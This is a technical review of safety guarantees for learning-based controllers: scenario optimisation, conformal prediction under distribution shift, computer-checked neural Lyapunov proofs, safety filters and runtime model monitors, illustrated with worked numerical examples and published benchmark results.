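*Learning-Based Optimal Control with Performance Guarantees for Unknown Systems with Latent States* (Lefringhausen, Srithasan and colleagues, 2023) applies this to a simulated plant with two state variables, only one of which has a sensor. The form of the equations is known, but not their coefficients. From 2,000 recorded commands and measurements, a sampling algorithm generates 200 scenarios, each a combination of coefficients, hidden states and noise that is plausible given the data. The optimiser then plans 41 commands that keep the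 output above 2 from step 20 to step 25. In one example, 7 of the 200 scenarios were enough to produce the same commands, so the probability of violating the constraint was at most 10.22%, with 99% confidence. If the finished commands had been tested on 200 fresh scenarios and passed them all, the bound would have been 2.3%, though the test might well have revealed some violations.

Lefringhausen and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 100 times with new data. The solver found commands in 81 cases. For these, the bound averaged 11.02%, and the simulated plant violated the limit in 4 cases, or 4.94%. They conclude that the plant is somewhat safer than the theory guarantees. But with only 81 runs, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 11%, so the bound may be less conservative than it appears. Calculating the bound took more than four hours per case on one processor core, compared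 with six minutes for the commands.

The theorem assumes that the real plant is drawn at random from a distribution the engineer specifies in advance. In the simulation, the data, starting states and noise varied between runs, but the plant stayed the same. The 4.94% is therefore a rate for one plant, whereas the theorem gives an average over many plants.

Lefringhausen and colleagues also tested the method with one of its assumptions violated. They replaced the known equations with general-purpose functions that cannot represent the plant exactly, so the theorem no longer applied. With 100 scenarios, the solver succeeded in 77 of 100 cases, and 2 of those 77 violated the limit (2.60%). The wider uncertainty led to more cautious commands, and the average cost was about three times as high. This result is encouraging for the method as a heuristic, but it covers only one plant and one kind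 of wrong model, and the noise in the operating phase still came from the same source as the noise in the data.

### Risk per step and average cost

Some guarantees limit the risk of each step, which can be far too weak for a long run. If each step independently carries a 1% risk of violation, the probability of completing 1,000 steps without one is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004.

A violation is then practically certain. At 100 steps per second, this run lasts ten seconds.

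If the violations are not independent, the total risk can be much lower. In the extreme case, one run in a hundred violates the limit at every step and the others never do, so the risk for the whole run is 1%, the same as the risk at each step. A designer who does not know how the violations depend on each other can divide the permitted risk by the number of steps, because the risk of any violation during the run is never more than the sum of the risks at each step. For a total risk of 1% over 1,000 steps, each step is allowed a risk of only 0.001%, and conformal prediction needs at least 99,999 calibration errors to give a finite bound at that level.

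Reinforcement learning often uses another kind of limit. A Markov decision process describes a plant whose next state depends, with some randomness, only on the present state and command. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost and requires

expected total cost ≤ d.

The designer looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy this condition. Suppose the cost is how far the state exceeds its limit and d = 0.01. A policy that exceeds the limit by 0.01 in every run satisfies the condition. So does a policy that stays within the limit in 999 of every 1,000 runs and exceeds it by 10 in the other. If the machine breaks at an excess of 5, the designer would want the first policy, but the condition does not distinguish between them.

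The condition still limits severe failures somewhat, since a cost of 10 or more has a probability of at most 0.01/10 = 0.1%. If the designer sets the cost to 1 for any run with a violation and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of a violation. The condition then limits how often violations occur but not how severe they are.

Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction to limit the expected value of any loss that changes in only one direction as the designer increases a parameter. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) notes that *Conformal Policy Control*, an earlier method for choosing policies, guarantees its risk limit only in expectation.

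### A test on learned world models

Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, use conformal prediction for robots that see only camera images. One neural network compresses the images into a handful of numbers, and another, the world model, predicts how these numbers change after a command. Robust MPC plans with the world model and surrounds the plan with a tube that should contain the real states. Conformal prediction sets both the size of the prediction errors that the tube allows for and the threshold of a learned classifier that recognises forbidden states. The proof divides the permitted failure probability by the number of steps in the plan.

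The experiments covered three simulated tasks, with 35 trials of each. A two-joint arm had to avoid a range of joint angles, a robot had to carry a cube without lifting its gripper above 9 cm, and two robot arms had to move a rope over an obstacle. The last column gives the results for a similar planner that respected the learned limits but had no tubes.

| Task | Miscoverage set for the error bound | Safe trials with tubes | Safe trials without tubes |
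|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Cube | 10% | 94.29% | 30.56% |
| Rope | 40% | 100% | 69.44% |

The tubes made a large difference on the cube and rope tasks. The arm was safe without them, so the arm task does not test the error bound. The 35 trials are weak evidence for the stated probabilities. With no failures, the 95% upper limit on the risk is 8.2%, and with the cube's two failures it is about 17%. The theorem also covers only a single plan of 5 or 10 steps. The controller makes a new plan at every step, and the recorded training runs lasted up to 100 steps, so the theorem does not bound the risk of a whole task.

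The proof assumes that the prediction errors during operation are exchangeable with those in the calibration data. Nath and colleagues took the calibration data from expert runs they also used to train the models, and argue that operation resembles these runs. This is doubtful for the cube, because they report that the robot naturally tends to lift it. The safe planner is meant to prevent that, so it is designed to behave differently from the experts. To limit the difference, the planner must keep its tubes inside a region that contains 90% of the calibration states, but the errors within this region can still follow a different distribution from the calibration errors.

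No reported experiment tests exchangeability by changing the conditions. The safety trials vary starts and goals within the same simulators. The rope planner ran on the real robot without tubes.

### How a new controller changes the data

The difficulty with the cube is general. A controller partly determines which states the plant visits, so changing the controller after calibration changes the distribution of the errors.

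In the earlier example, plant B has a learned coefficient of 1.5 and a model error of 0.1x. If a cautious controller keeps |x| below 0.3 during calibration, the error never exceeds 0.03, and neither does the conformal bound. An engineer might then rely on this bound to run the plant closer to its limit, where the error is 0.1. There the bound is too small by more than a factor of three, even though the calibration runs were genuine and the quantile rule was applied correctly.

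Optimisation can make this worse. Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, explains that a learned controller may choose actions that look good only because its model is wrong about them. Kang's remedy is to restrict the controller to states that have plenty of data and from which it can remain among such states. These states resemble an invariant set defined by data instead of physical limits. But the function that identifies them is learned, and Kang acknowledges that distribution shift can degrade it too.

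In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) construct a case in which a conformal bound makes a safe control loop unsafe. In the model, the state x changes at a rate equal to the command u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u. The state starts between 0 and 1 and must stay at or above 0. During calibration the command is always −0.3, so the state rises and every run is safe. The 90% bound on the model error is about 1.34.

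The engineer now builds this margin into a control barrier function, which requires

u + 0.5x ≥ 1.34.

For x between 0 and 1, the command is then at least 0.84. According to the model, this pushes the state up, away from the limit. In reality it pushes the state down, and every run violates the limit within two units of time. The model error also exceeds 1.34 in every run, so the real coverage is zero instead of 90%. A short experiment would have shown that the model has the wrong sign. The example shows that the guarantee can fail completely, but it is not evidence of how often this happens.

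The 2025 paper gives a less contrived example, in which a simulated car drives past a pedestrian who moves away from it. The prediction of the pedestrian's path ignores this reaction, and the planner must keep the car outside a tube around the predicted path. When the car used a bound from the first round of data, or from data without interaction, the share of actual paths inside the tube fell to almost zero, against a target of 90%. Recalibrating with 1,000 runs after each change of plan did not prevent the drop in the early rounds, because each bound came from runs of the previous plan. A pedestrian can be outside the tube without being hit, so these figures are not collision rates.

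In a second simulation, with six quadcopters, all the methods avoided every collision, whether or not they accounted for the shift. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other quadcopters, which had learned to avoid collisions and hardly changed their behaviour when the controller changed.

### What the newer methods assume instead

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues add a margin for the change of controller. If q is the newly calibrated radius of the tube and r the one in use, the next radius r′ has to satisfy

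r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

κ limits how much the prediction error can grow when the radius changes. If the calibrated radius q is smaller than the current radius r and κ is below 1, the smallest solution for the next radius is (q + κr)/(1 + κ). For the quadcopters, κ was 0.6, the starting radius was 8 m and the first calibrated radius was about 1.31 m, so the next radius was (1.31 + 0.6 · 8)/1.6 ≈ 3.82 m. After a few more rounds the radius settled at about 1 m, even though κ was above the limit of 1/3 that the convergence proof requires. In both simulations, coverage stayed at or above its target.

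The margin is valid only if κ is large enough. Its derivation requires Lipschitz constants for the plant and for everything that reacts to it, including the pedestrian, which raises the same problem as in the previous section. According to the 2026 paper, the underlying constant grows exponentially with the length of the run and may be very conservative for long runs. The paper suggests estimating the constant from data, but this has the same problem.

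Other conformal methods replace exchangeability with different assumptions:

| Method | What it needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted | How much more or less likely each calibration run is under the new conditions | The engineer usually has to estimate these ratios |
| Ambiguity set | A limit on how far the new distribution is from the old one | The engineer has to know the limit |
| Adaptive | Observed errors during operation, to adjust the bound | It generally gives no probability that the plant is safe |
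| Adversarially robust, as above | A limit on how much the error can grow | It relies on Lipschitz constants |

Weighting is attractive when the engineer knows exactly how the controller changed. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reviews versions for data that depend on the policy's own earlier choices, but reports that their practical use has been limited because the weights are hard to calculate, especially with many variables. Weighting cannot help if the new controller produces runs that the old one never did. In the example with the wrong sign, every calibration command was −0.3 and every later command was positive, so the old runs contain no information about the new ones.

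An engineer can avoid these assumptions about the shift by holding the new controller fixed and recalibrating on runs collected under it. In a simulator, this takes only computing time. On a real car, the engineer would have to run the new controller before any valid bound covered it. If the results lead the engineer to change the controller again, the new bound will not cover the changed controller.

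## Computer-checked proofs for neural controllers

A Lyapunov function can support the claim that, from every state in a region, the next step brings the loop closer to its equilibrium. This is a stronger claim than test runs can support. Anyone can check it by hand for plants A and B. When the controller is a neural network, the check is far too long to do by hand, so researchers use a computer. The computer can cover infinitely many states because it works with formulas instead of trials, but this also means it needs a formula for the plant.

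### Writing both functions as networks

A neural network computes weighted sums of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and repeats this over several layers. One common nonlinear function is the ReLU, max(0, z). Two ReLUs are enough to write plant A's Lyapunov function:

V(x) = |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Plant B's controller, u = −x limited to ±1, is also a small network:

u = 1 − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x − 1)

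Larger networks can represent functions that no one would think of writing down. This is useful because there is no general method for finding a Lyapunov function for a nonlinear plant. Some stable systems with simple equations have no polynomial Lyapunov function.

The designer can build two of the three Lyapunov conditions into the network, so that V is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, compare several ways of doing this, including

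V(x) = ReLU(g(x) − g(0)) + ε‖x‖₁,

where g is any network, ε is a small positive number and ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the state variables. Both terms are zero at x = 0, and the second is positive everywhere else. That leaves only the decrease to check.

### Train, search, retrain

Most methods run a loop with four steps:

1. Train V, and often the controller too, on sampled states, with a penalty wherever V fails to fall.
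2. Search the whole region for a counterexample, a state at which V does not fall.
3. If the search finds one, add it to the training data and return to step 1.
4. Stop when the search proves that there is no counterexample, or when time runs out.

Gao's *Correct-by-Learning Methods for Reliable Control* describes an early version from 2019 in which the search used dReal, a solver that decides, up to a small tolerance, whether any real numbers satisfy a given set of formulas. It could often handle reasonably small networks.

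Many newer tools split the region into cells and compute an upper bound on V(x⁺) − V(x) for each cell. If the bound is negative, V is proven to decrease everywhere in the cell. Otherwise, the tool splits the cell and tries again.

In Plant B without a disturbance, for example, a cell from a to b, with both between 0 and 1, has V(x⁺) at most 0.5b and V(x) at least a, so the change in V is at most 0.5b − a. For the cell from 0.5 to 1 this bound is 0, which is too weak to prove that V decreases, although V falls by at least 0.25 there. Splitting the cell in half gives bounds of −0.125 and −0.25, so both halves pass.

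Plant B's actuator cannot bring the state back from beyond 2, so a search of the region |x| ≤ 3 would return counterexamples, such as x = 2.5, that retraining cannot remove. The loop would run until its time limit unless the engineer chose a smaller region.

Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, choose the pieces differently. Their tool cuts the region along the kinks of the ReLU network, so that V is linear within each piece and only the plant's nonlinearity remains. In their robot arm experiment, a candidate for V from early in training had counterexamples in 545 pieces, and a late one had a counterexample in just one. The leading general-purpose verifier, α,β-CROWN, found a counterexample to the early candidate in 2.6 seconds but needed almost 53 minutes for the late one. Hyperlyve found the late candidate's counterexample in 13 seconds. Random tests would probably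 have missed it, so a candidate that passes many tests may still be wrong.

A proof that V decreases throughout a region does not show that the state stays there. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore compute the smallest value of V among the states outside the region that the plant could reach in one step from inside it. A trajectory that starts inside with V below this value can never leave, because V would have to increase.

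Yarbrough and colleagues instead report stability for the whole box that they check. One of their test systems is

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂,

in the box where both variables lie between −10 and 10. From the corner (10, 10), x₁ climbs to about 8,100 before it returns. This system is stable from every start, so the conclusion is true, but a check inside the box can't establish it for a trajectory that leaves. It also means that the size of this box is not directly comparable with the regions that other tools certify.

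### The region near the equilibrium

In the cell calculation for plant B, a cell that starts at a = 0 has the bound 0.5b, which is positive however small b is. Splitting the cell always leaves another cell that touches zero. Other tools have the same difficulty because the decrease shrinks to zero at the equilibrium, so most tools exclude a small set around it.

In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025), Li, Zhong and colleagues use a network for V that need not be exactly zero at the equilibrium, so small violations nearby are unavoidable. Their proof excludes a set around the equilibrium, and they consider it sufficient for most practical needs if that set is small enough. Ledesma Martin and Pauli point out that a proof with such a gap does not establish asymptotic stability. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear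 Systems* (2025) presents a method meant to close the gap. An engineer can sometimes close it separately by linearising the model and checking its eigenvalues, provided the excluded set is small enough for the linear model to establish stability there.

If nobody closes the gap, the state might enter the excluded set and come out again. Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, deal with this for plants with random disturbances. They require V to fall on average by a fixed amount wherever it is at least M. If V changes by at most L per unit of state and no step is longer than Δ, then one step from a state with V below M can raise V to at most M + LΔ. They also require V to be at least M + LΔ + δ everywhere outside the target region. The probability of leaving the target region after reaching the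 part where V is at most M is then no more than

p = (M + LΔ) / (M + LΔ + δ).

With M = 1, LΔ = 2 and δ = 1, p is 0.75. The state may leave the region a few times, but the probability that it leaves ten times is at most 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 6%, and it eventually stays inside with probability 1.

### What the tools can verify

Yarbrough and colleagues ran Hyperlyve and three other tools with a limit of one hour per run. The times include training. Fossil and LyZNet both use dReal.

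| | States | Neural controller | Hyperlyve | Fossil | LyZNet | Li, Zhong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | yes | 11 s | 703 s | 318 s | 595 s |
| Lorenz system | 3 | no | 43 s | timeout | 251 s | 425 s |
| Two-joint robot arm | 4 | yes | 3,194 s | timeout | timeout | no usable proof |
| Epidemic in a network | 10 | no | 77 s | timeout | not run | not run |
| Approximate radius left out | | | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

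The comparison comes from the fastest tool's developers, and the networks and certified regions differ between tools, but it gives a fair idea of the scale. The largest system with a neural controller has four state variables, and the proof covers joint angles within 22.5 degrees of the equilibrium. Checking the finished Lyapunov function for the arm took 143 seconds, so most of the 53 minutes was spent on training and failed candidates. The epidemic model has more states but no neural controller, and it took far less time.

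Each added state variable multiplies the number of cells to check. A grid with 100 cells per variable has 10,000 cells for two variables, 100 million for four and 10²⁰ for ten. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* uses bounds on the network's slope and curvature, which add slightly to the computation for each cell but greatly reduce the number of cells. Li, Zhong and colleagues report checks 40 to 10,000 times faster than with dReal. But Yarbrough and colleagues prove that the problem is co-NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

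For small systems the process has become fairly routine. Ledesma Martin and Pauli trained and verified controllers for a pendulum and a path-following vehicle, each with two state variables. They tried six forms of V on each system, with five runs per form, and 59 of the 60 runs produced a proof within 15 minutes. Average times ranged from just over one minute to six minutes. A neural V didn't always certify a larger region than a simple quadratic V. On the pendulum, the best network's region was 2.5 times as large on average, but on the vehicle the quadratic V's region was 2.3 times as large as the best network's.

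### How much model error a proof tolerates

All these proofs are about a model of the plant. Yarbrough and colleagues assume that the equations are exactly right, and Ledesma Martin and Pauli also treat them as known. For a quadrotor benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the proof is about an approximation of a model, because the benchmark replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small network trained to approximate them. The replacement was made so that verifiers only have to handle ReLUs.

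A finished proof can nevertheless say how wrong the model may be. Suppose the model predicts the next state x̂⁺ and the plant arrives at x⁺ = x̂⁺ + e. If V falls by at least d in every step of the model and changes by at most L per unit of state, then

V(x⁺) ≤ V(x̂⁺) + L|e| ≤ V(x) − d + L|e|.

V cannot rise as long as |e| ≤ d/L. With d = 0.02 and L = 4, the proof tolerates a one-step model error of up to

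0.02 / 4 = 0.005.

At exactly 0.005, V might stop falling. At 0.003 it still falls by at least 0.02 − 4 · 0.003 = 0.008 per step, so the loop converges more slowly than in the model.

Both numbers are within reach of existing tools. The cell check already produces an upper bound on the change of V in each cell, and the worst of these gives d. For L, the designer can use a network with a built-in limit on its slope. The best-performing networks in the study by Ledesma Martin and Pauli have the form

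V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖²,

where the construction of G ensures that it never stretches a distance by more than a factor of 2. On the vehicle's training region, where each state variable stays within ±3, this gives L ≈ 17. Tolerating an error of 0.005 there would require V to fall by at least 0.085 per step. Ledesma Martin and Pauli include a decrease margin in their training penalty but do not calculate a tolerance for model error.

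The excluded radius must also be at least as large as the tolerated error. V cannot fall by 0.02 where it is already below 0.02, and with L = 4 this includes every state within 0.005 of the equilibrium. For plant A with V = |x|, excluding |x| < 0.5 gives d = 0.25, L = 1 and a tolerance of 0.25. The excluded radius is then twice the tolerance, which matches plant A's earlier limit of 2w̄.

A tiny excluded set is an advantage only if the model is almost perfect. If a discrete-time proof leaves out a radius of 0.000001, it tolerates a model error of at most 0.000001 at the edge of that set. An engineer whose model is accurate to 0.005 gains more from excluding a larger set and knowing the margin outside it. Similar reasoning applies in continuous time to errors in the state's rate of change.

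The assumption that the model is accurate can be tested once it has a numerical error bound, here 0.005. The engineer records a state, the command and the next state, then checks whether the model's prediction of the next state is off by more than 0.005. A single error of 0.006 refutes the assumption if the sensors are precise enough to measure it reliably. Steps that pass give only statistical support, but the proof needs the bound to hold at every step.

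The test also has to cover the states that the new controller will visit. The sensors must be accurate enough too, because readings off by 0.01 cannot show whether the model is right to within 0.005.

### Sensors, delay and sampling

Anything else that makes the next state differ from the prediction uses up the same 0.005. Most of these proofs let the controller read the exact state. Suppose instead that the reading is off by 0.01, the controller's command changes by up to 10 per unit of state, and one unit of command moves the next state by 0.05. The error in the next state is then up to

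0.01 · 10 · 0.05 = 0.005,

which leaves nothing for the model. A controller with steep slopes therefore needs better sensors, even if it has the same Lyapunov function.

A delay can do more damage. If plant B's command arrives one step late, the loop becomes

xₖ₊₁ = 1.5xₖ − xₖ₋₁.

According to the proof, the deviation halves at every step. With the delay, a loop that starts with two readings of 0.2 swings between about −0.21 and 0.21 forever. An engineer can include the delay in the model by treating the previous state as an extra state variable, and the verifier would then reject the controller. But each step of delay adds at least one variable, so a 50-millisecond delay in a loop that runs 100 times per second adds at least five, and the tools work poorly with more than a few.

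Sampling causes trouble when the proof is in continuous time, as it is for Hyperlyve and for Li, Zhong and colleagues. The proof assumes that the command changes continuously with the state, whereas a digital controller holds each command until the next sample. Take a plant with dx/dt = x + u and the controller u = −10x. In continuous time dx/dt = −9x, so the state converges quickly. If the controller samples every h seconds, the state at the next sample is

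x⁺ = (10 − 9eʰ)x.

| Sampling interval h | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 0.25 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor per sample | 0.05 | −0.99 | −1.56 |

At 0.1 seconds the loop works very well. At 0.2 seconds it barely converges, and at 0.25 seconds it overshoots further each time. The continuous-time Lyapunov proof is correct, but it doesn't exactly describe any of these loops.

Proofs in discrete time avoid this problem only if the discrete model is accurate. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use steps of 0.05 seconds and the forward Euler method, which treats the speed as constant during each step. At its full torque of 6 Nm, the motor alone turns their pendulum by about 0.19 radians, or 11 degrees, within one step. In the Euler model, the torque doesn't affect the angle until the next step. That difference is nearly 40 times the 0.005 in the example above. Better integration formulas would remove most of it, but the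 verifier would have to bound a more complicated model.

Actuator limits are the easiest of these gaps to close. Li, Zhong and colleagues pass the controller's output through a function that keeps it between −c and c, so their proof includes the limit. If a motor takes time to reach the commanded torque, the model needs another state variable.

### Arithmetic and software

A computer rounds the result of almost every operation in a controller, but most verifiers prove properties of the network as if its arithmetic were exact. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that such a proof may not hold for the network that actually runs. Rounding makes the result depend on the order of operations. In double precision with downward rounding, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next.

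Szász and colleagues used such differences to build networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but badly on particular hardware or at a particular precision. Every verifier they tested failed to bound the output of the deployed networks correctly. Doing the proof in higher precision doesn't help, because the deployed network still rounds. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit, as a promising alternative.

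Szász and colleagues built these networks to fail, and the networks were classifiers, not controllers. In an ordinary controller, single-precision rounding changes the result of each operation by less than one part in ten million, so the errors would have to grow enormously to exceed a margin of 0.005. Rounding is more worrying if someone may have tampered with the network, or if the proof has almost no margin, as is the case very close to the equilibrium.

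The verifier can also be wrong. Szász and colleagues cite a 2021 study that exploited numerical errors inside a solver. Yarbrough and colleagues report that RPM, an earlier tool for dividing ReLU networks into pieces, gives incorrect results when many boundaries meet at one point, as typically happens at the equilibrium of a ReLU Lyapunov function. Their own algorithm skips any piece too small to contain a ball of a set minimum radius, but their soundness proof relies on finding every piece.

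Researchers have looked for such errors more systematically in ordinary software. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reviewed and tested programs that run across several computers and have machine-checked proofs, and found serious bugs, mostly where the verified code relied on assumptions about unverified components. The study didn't cover control, so it gives no failure rate for neural controllers, but its findings suggest testing the sensor drivers, timing and actuator interface at least as thoroughly as the network that the proof covers.

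## Safety filters and checking assumptions during operation

Verifying a neural controller takes a long time, and engineers have to repeat the work whenever they retrain it. If they add a safety filter, they only have to verify the filter. The filter receives each command from the learned policy and either passes it to the actuator or changes it.

On plant B, the filter has to keep |x| ≤ 1 for every disturbance up to 0.5. The next state is 1.5x + u + w, so a command is safe if

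|1.5x + u| ≤ 0.5.

With the actuator limit of ±1, this allows commands from −0.5 to 0.5 at x = 0, commands from −1 to −0.4 at x = 0.6, and only the command −1 at x = 1. If the policy proposes 0.3 at x = 0.6, the filter sends −0.4, the nearest safe command. The invariance proof then holds for any policy, even one that outputs random numbers.

Some filters switch to a separate fallback policy instead of choosing the nearest safe command. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) notes that most existing filters use one of these two methods and that researchers have paid little attention to how a filter should intervene.

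### Three ways to find the safe commands

It is not enough to check that the next state is within its limits. Modares, Kiumarsi and Modares (2026), in *Data-based Low-conservative Nonlinear Safe Control Learning*, give an example that one can read as a cart with position p and speed v:

p⁺ = p + v, v⁺ = v + u.

The cart's position and speed must both stay within ±1, and the command within ±0.5. From p = 0.5 and v = 0.4, the command u = 0 takes the cart to 0.9, which is allowed. The next position is then 1.3, which is outside the limit, whatever the controller does, because a command changes the speed first and the position only one step later. The command −0.4 would have stopped the cart at 0.9. A filter therefore needs an invariant set, and the main kinds of filter represent this set differently.

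Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest such set in advance. It starts from the forbidden states and works backwards, adding every state from which the controller cannot guarantee avoiding them. Suppose plant B's disturbance can reach 0.6 and states above 1 are forbidden. From any state above 0.933, even the strongest command can lead to a state above 1, since 1.5 · 0.933 − 1 + 0.6 = 1. From any state above 0.889, it can lead to one above 0.933. Further rounds give 0.859 and 0.840, and the boundary approaches 0.8. No controller can therefore keep the state within a larger set than |x| ≤ 0.8, which u = −1.5x already achieves.

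A control barrier function (CBF) h, introduced earlier in continuous time, describes a safe set by a formula. Schoellig and colleagues give the version for discrete time:

h(x⁺) − h(x) ≥ −α(h(x)), with α(r) ≤ r.

At each step, the filter finds the command closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies this inequality. For plant B, take h = 1 − |x| and α(h) = a·h. Allowing for disturbances up to 0.5, the inequality becomes

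|1.5x + u| ≤ 0.5 − (1 − a)(1 − |x|).

With a = 1, this is the rule from the start of the section. With a = 0.5, the filter is more conservative, and at x = 0.6 it requires a command of −0.6 or lower instead of −0.4 or lower. If a is below 0.5, no command satisfies the inequality at x = 0, so the function is not a valid CBF for this disturbance and the filter has no command to output.

A predictive safety filter plans a backup trajectory at every step. The plan must respect all limits and end in a terminal set, as in MPC, and its first command should be as close as possible to the one the policy proposes. Suppose plant B has no disturbance, the terminal set is |x| ≤ 0.2, and the policy proposes 0.3 at x = 0.6. A filter that plans one step ahead must reach the terminal set in that step, so it sends −0.7. With two steps it sends −0.1, and with three it sends 0.1. A longer plan changes nothing,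 because any command above 0.1 would take the next state past its limit of 1. A simpler variant, model predictive shielding, simulates one fixed backup policy instead of optimising a plan.

| Filter | Prepared in advance | Calculated at each step | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | The largest safe set, usually on a grid | A stored value for the state | The grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables |
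| Control barrier function | A valid function h | The nearest command that satisfies one inequality | Finding h for a nonlinear plant |
| Predictive | A small terminal set with a local controller | A complete backup plan | Solving the planning problem in time |

### What the filter still assumes

All three filters take the measured state and a proposed command as input and return a command. None of them requires information about how the policy works, but all of them require a model of the plant, an accurate state measurement, a disturbance bound and a backup command that the actuator can deliver.

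At x = 1 on plant B, the only safe command is −1, and a small error in the model coefficient, the actuator or the sensor can push the next state past the limit. If the true coefficient is 1.6, the next state can reach 1.6 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.1. It can also reach 1.1 if the coefficient is correct but the actuator delivers only −0.9. If the sensor reads 0.9 instead of 1, the filter allows the command −0.85, and the next state can reach 1.15.

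Once the state is outside the safe set, the filter may find no safe command. According to *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024), unmodelled dynamics and sensor noise often leave predictive methods with hard limits without a solution in practice. An engineer therefore has to decide beforehand how the filter should respond, for example by allowing a penalised violation of the limits.

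### Filters in tests

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) tests a safety filter on real robots with policies learned from demonstrations. The filter slows the robot when a person is nearby but keeps it on the path the policy chose. Without a filter, the robot was in an unsafe state 56% of the time, and every run contained a violation. There were no violations with the filter. The robot's success rate was also 37% higher than with a CBF filter, which often pushed it off the path and into states unlike those in the training data, from which the policy struggled to recover. A filter can therefore make a policy worse at its task even when every command is safe, because it changes which states the policy encounters.

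When the filter is learned, violations often remain. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) compared two filters on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated benchmark tasks. One simulated the backup policy before passing a command and had no violations. The other used a learned estimate of the outcome and had some violations, though far fewer than the unfiltered baselines.

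*Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026) tested a learned filter on two tasks, with these shares of safe runs:

| Task | No filter | Filter trained beforehand | Filter updated during operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transporting | 57.8% | 18.2% | 80.2% |
| Gathering | 45.5% | 27.3% | 63.6% |

Using the filter trained beforehand was worse than using no filter. The paper concludes that the filter has to adapt to the current policy and environment, so this filter does depend on the policy. Even with the updated filter, about one run in five was unsafe on the easier task.

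*FAITH* (2026) gives a more encouraging result. A new policy trained behind its fixed, learned filter reached a safety rate of 100% in one test, while an unfiltered policy in another test reached 21.5%. Leaving runs under the backup policy out of the filter's training data lowered the safety rate, perhaps because the filter was then applied to situations unlike any in that data.

### Comparing predicted with measured motion

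Since a filter depends on its model, engineers can add a monitor that checks the model while the plant runs. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Platzer presents joint work with Fulton in which a proof about the model allows several actions in each state, and the policy learns to choose among them.

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) uses a controller monitor to check each command before execution and a model monitor to check the plant's motion afterwards.

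For a car with speed v, position p and acceleration a, the model predicts that after t seconds

new speed = v + at

new position = p + vt + at²/2.

If the car travels at 10 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s², it should have slowed to 9.5 m/s and moved 0.975 m after 0.1 seconds. If the measured speed is 9.8 m/s, the brakes are slowing the car less than the model predicts.

Real measurements never match the model exactly, so the monitor needs tolerances. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, derive monitors that check whether any permitted error could explain the measurements. If the real braking may differ from the command by up to 1 m/s², the monitor accepts speeds from 9.4 to 9.6 m/s.

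Sensor errors can hide slow changes. Suppose a nearby aircraft is assumed to fly at constant speed, and the sensor may be off by up to 0.1. Two successive readings can then differ by 0.2 without contradicting the assumption. If the readings are 0.5, 0.65, 0.8 and 0.95, each differs from the last by only 0.15, so a monitor that compares neighbouring readings never raises an alarm.

Mitsch and Platzer address this by keeping a running estimate of the possible true values. The first reading puts the speed between 0.4 and 0.6, and the second between 0.55 and 0.75, which leaves 0.55 to 0.6. The third reading puts it at 0.7 or more, so the monitor raises an alarm because no constant speed fits all three. The proof assumes that the sensor's error never exceeds its stated bound. Mitsch and Platzer leave faulty sensors to sensor fusion, which combines several sensors to detect faults and correct outliers.

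### When the alarm comes too late

Mitsch and Platzer's recovery theorem for model violations requires the fallback to act from the start of the violation. But a model monitor detects a violation only from its effects, and because "there is no way of reverting time", as they write, the fallback can act only after the violation has started.

Suppose plant B runs under u = −x, and the monitor raises an alarm when the disturbance it calculates, x⁺ − 1.5x − u, exceeds 0.5 in magnitude. The fallback is the stronger controller from earlier, u = −1.5x limited to ±1. A constant disturbance of 0.6 then begins.

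If it first occurs at x = 0, the next state is 0.6 and the monitor raises the alarm. The fallback then holds the plant at 0.6, as in the earlier example.

If the disturbance first acts when x = 1, the next state is 1.5 − 1 + 0.6 = 1.1, so the plant has already exceeded its limit when the alarm is raised. Applying the strongest command at each step then gives states of 1.25, 1.48 and 1.81, and no permitted command can bring the state back within the limit while the disturbance lasts.

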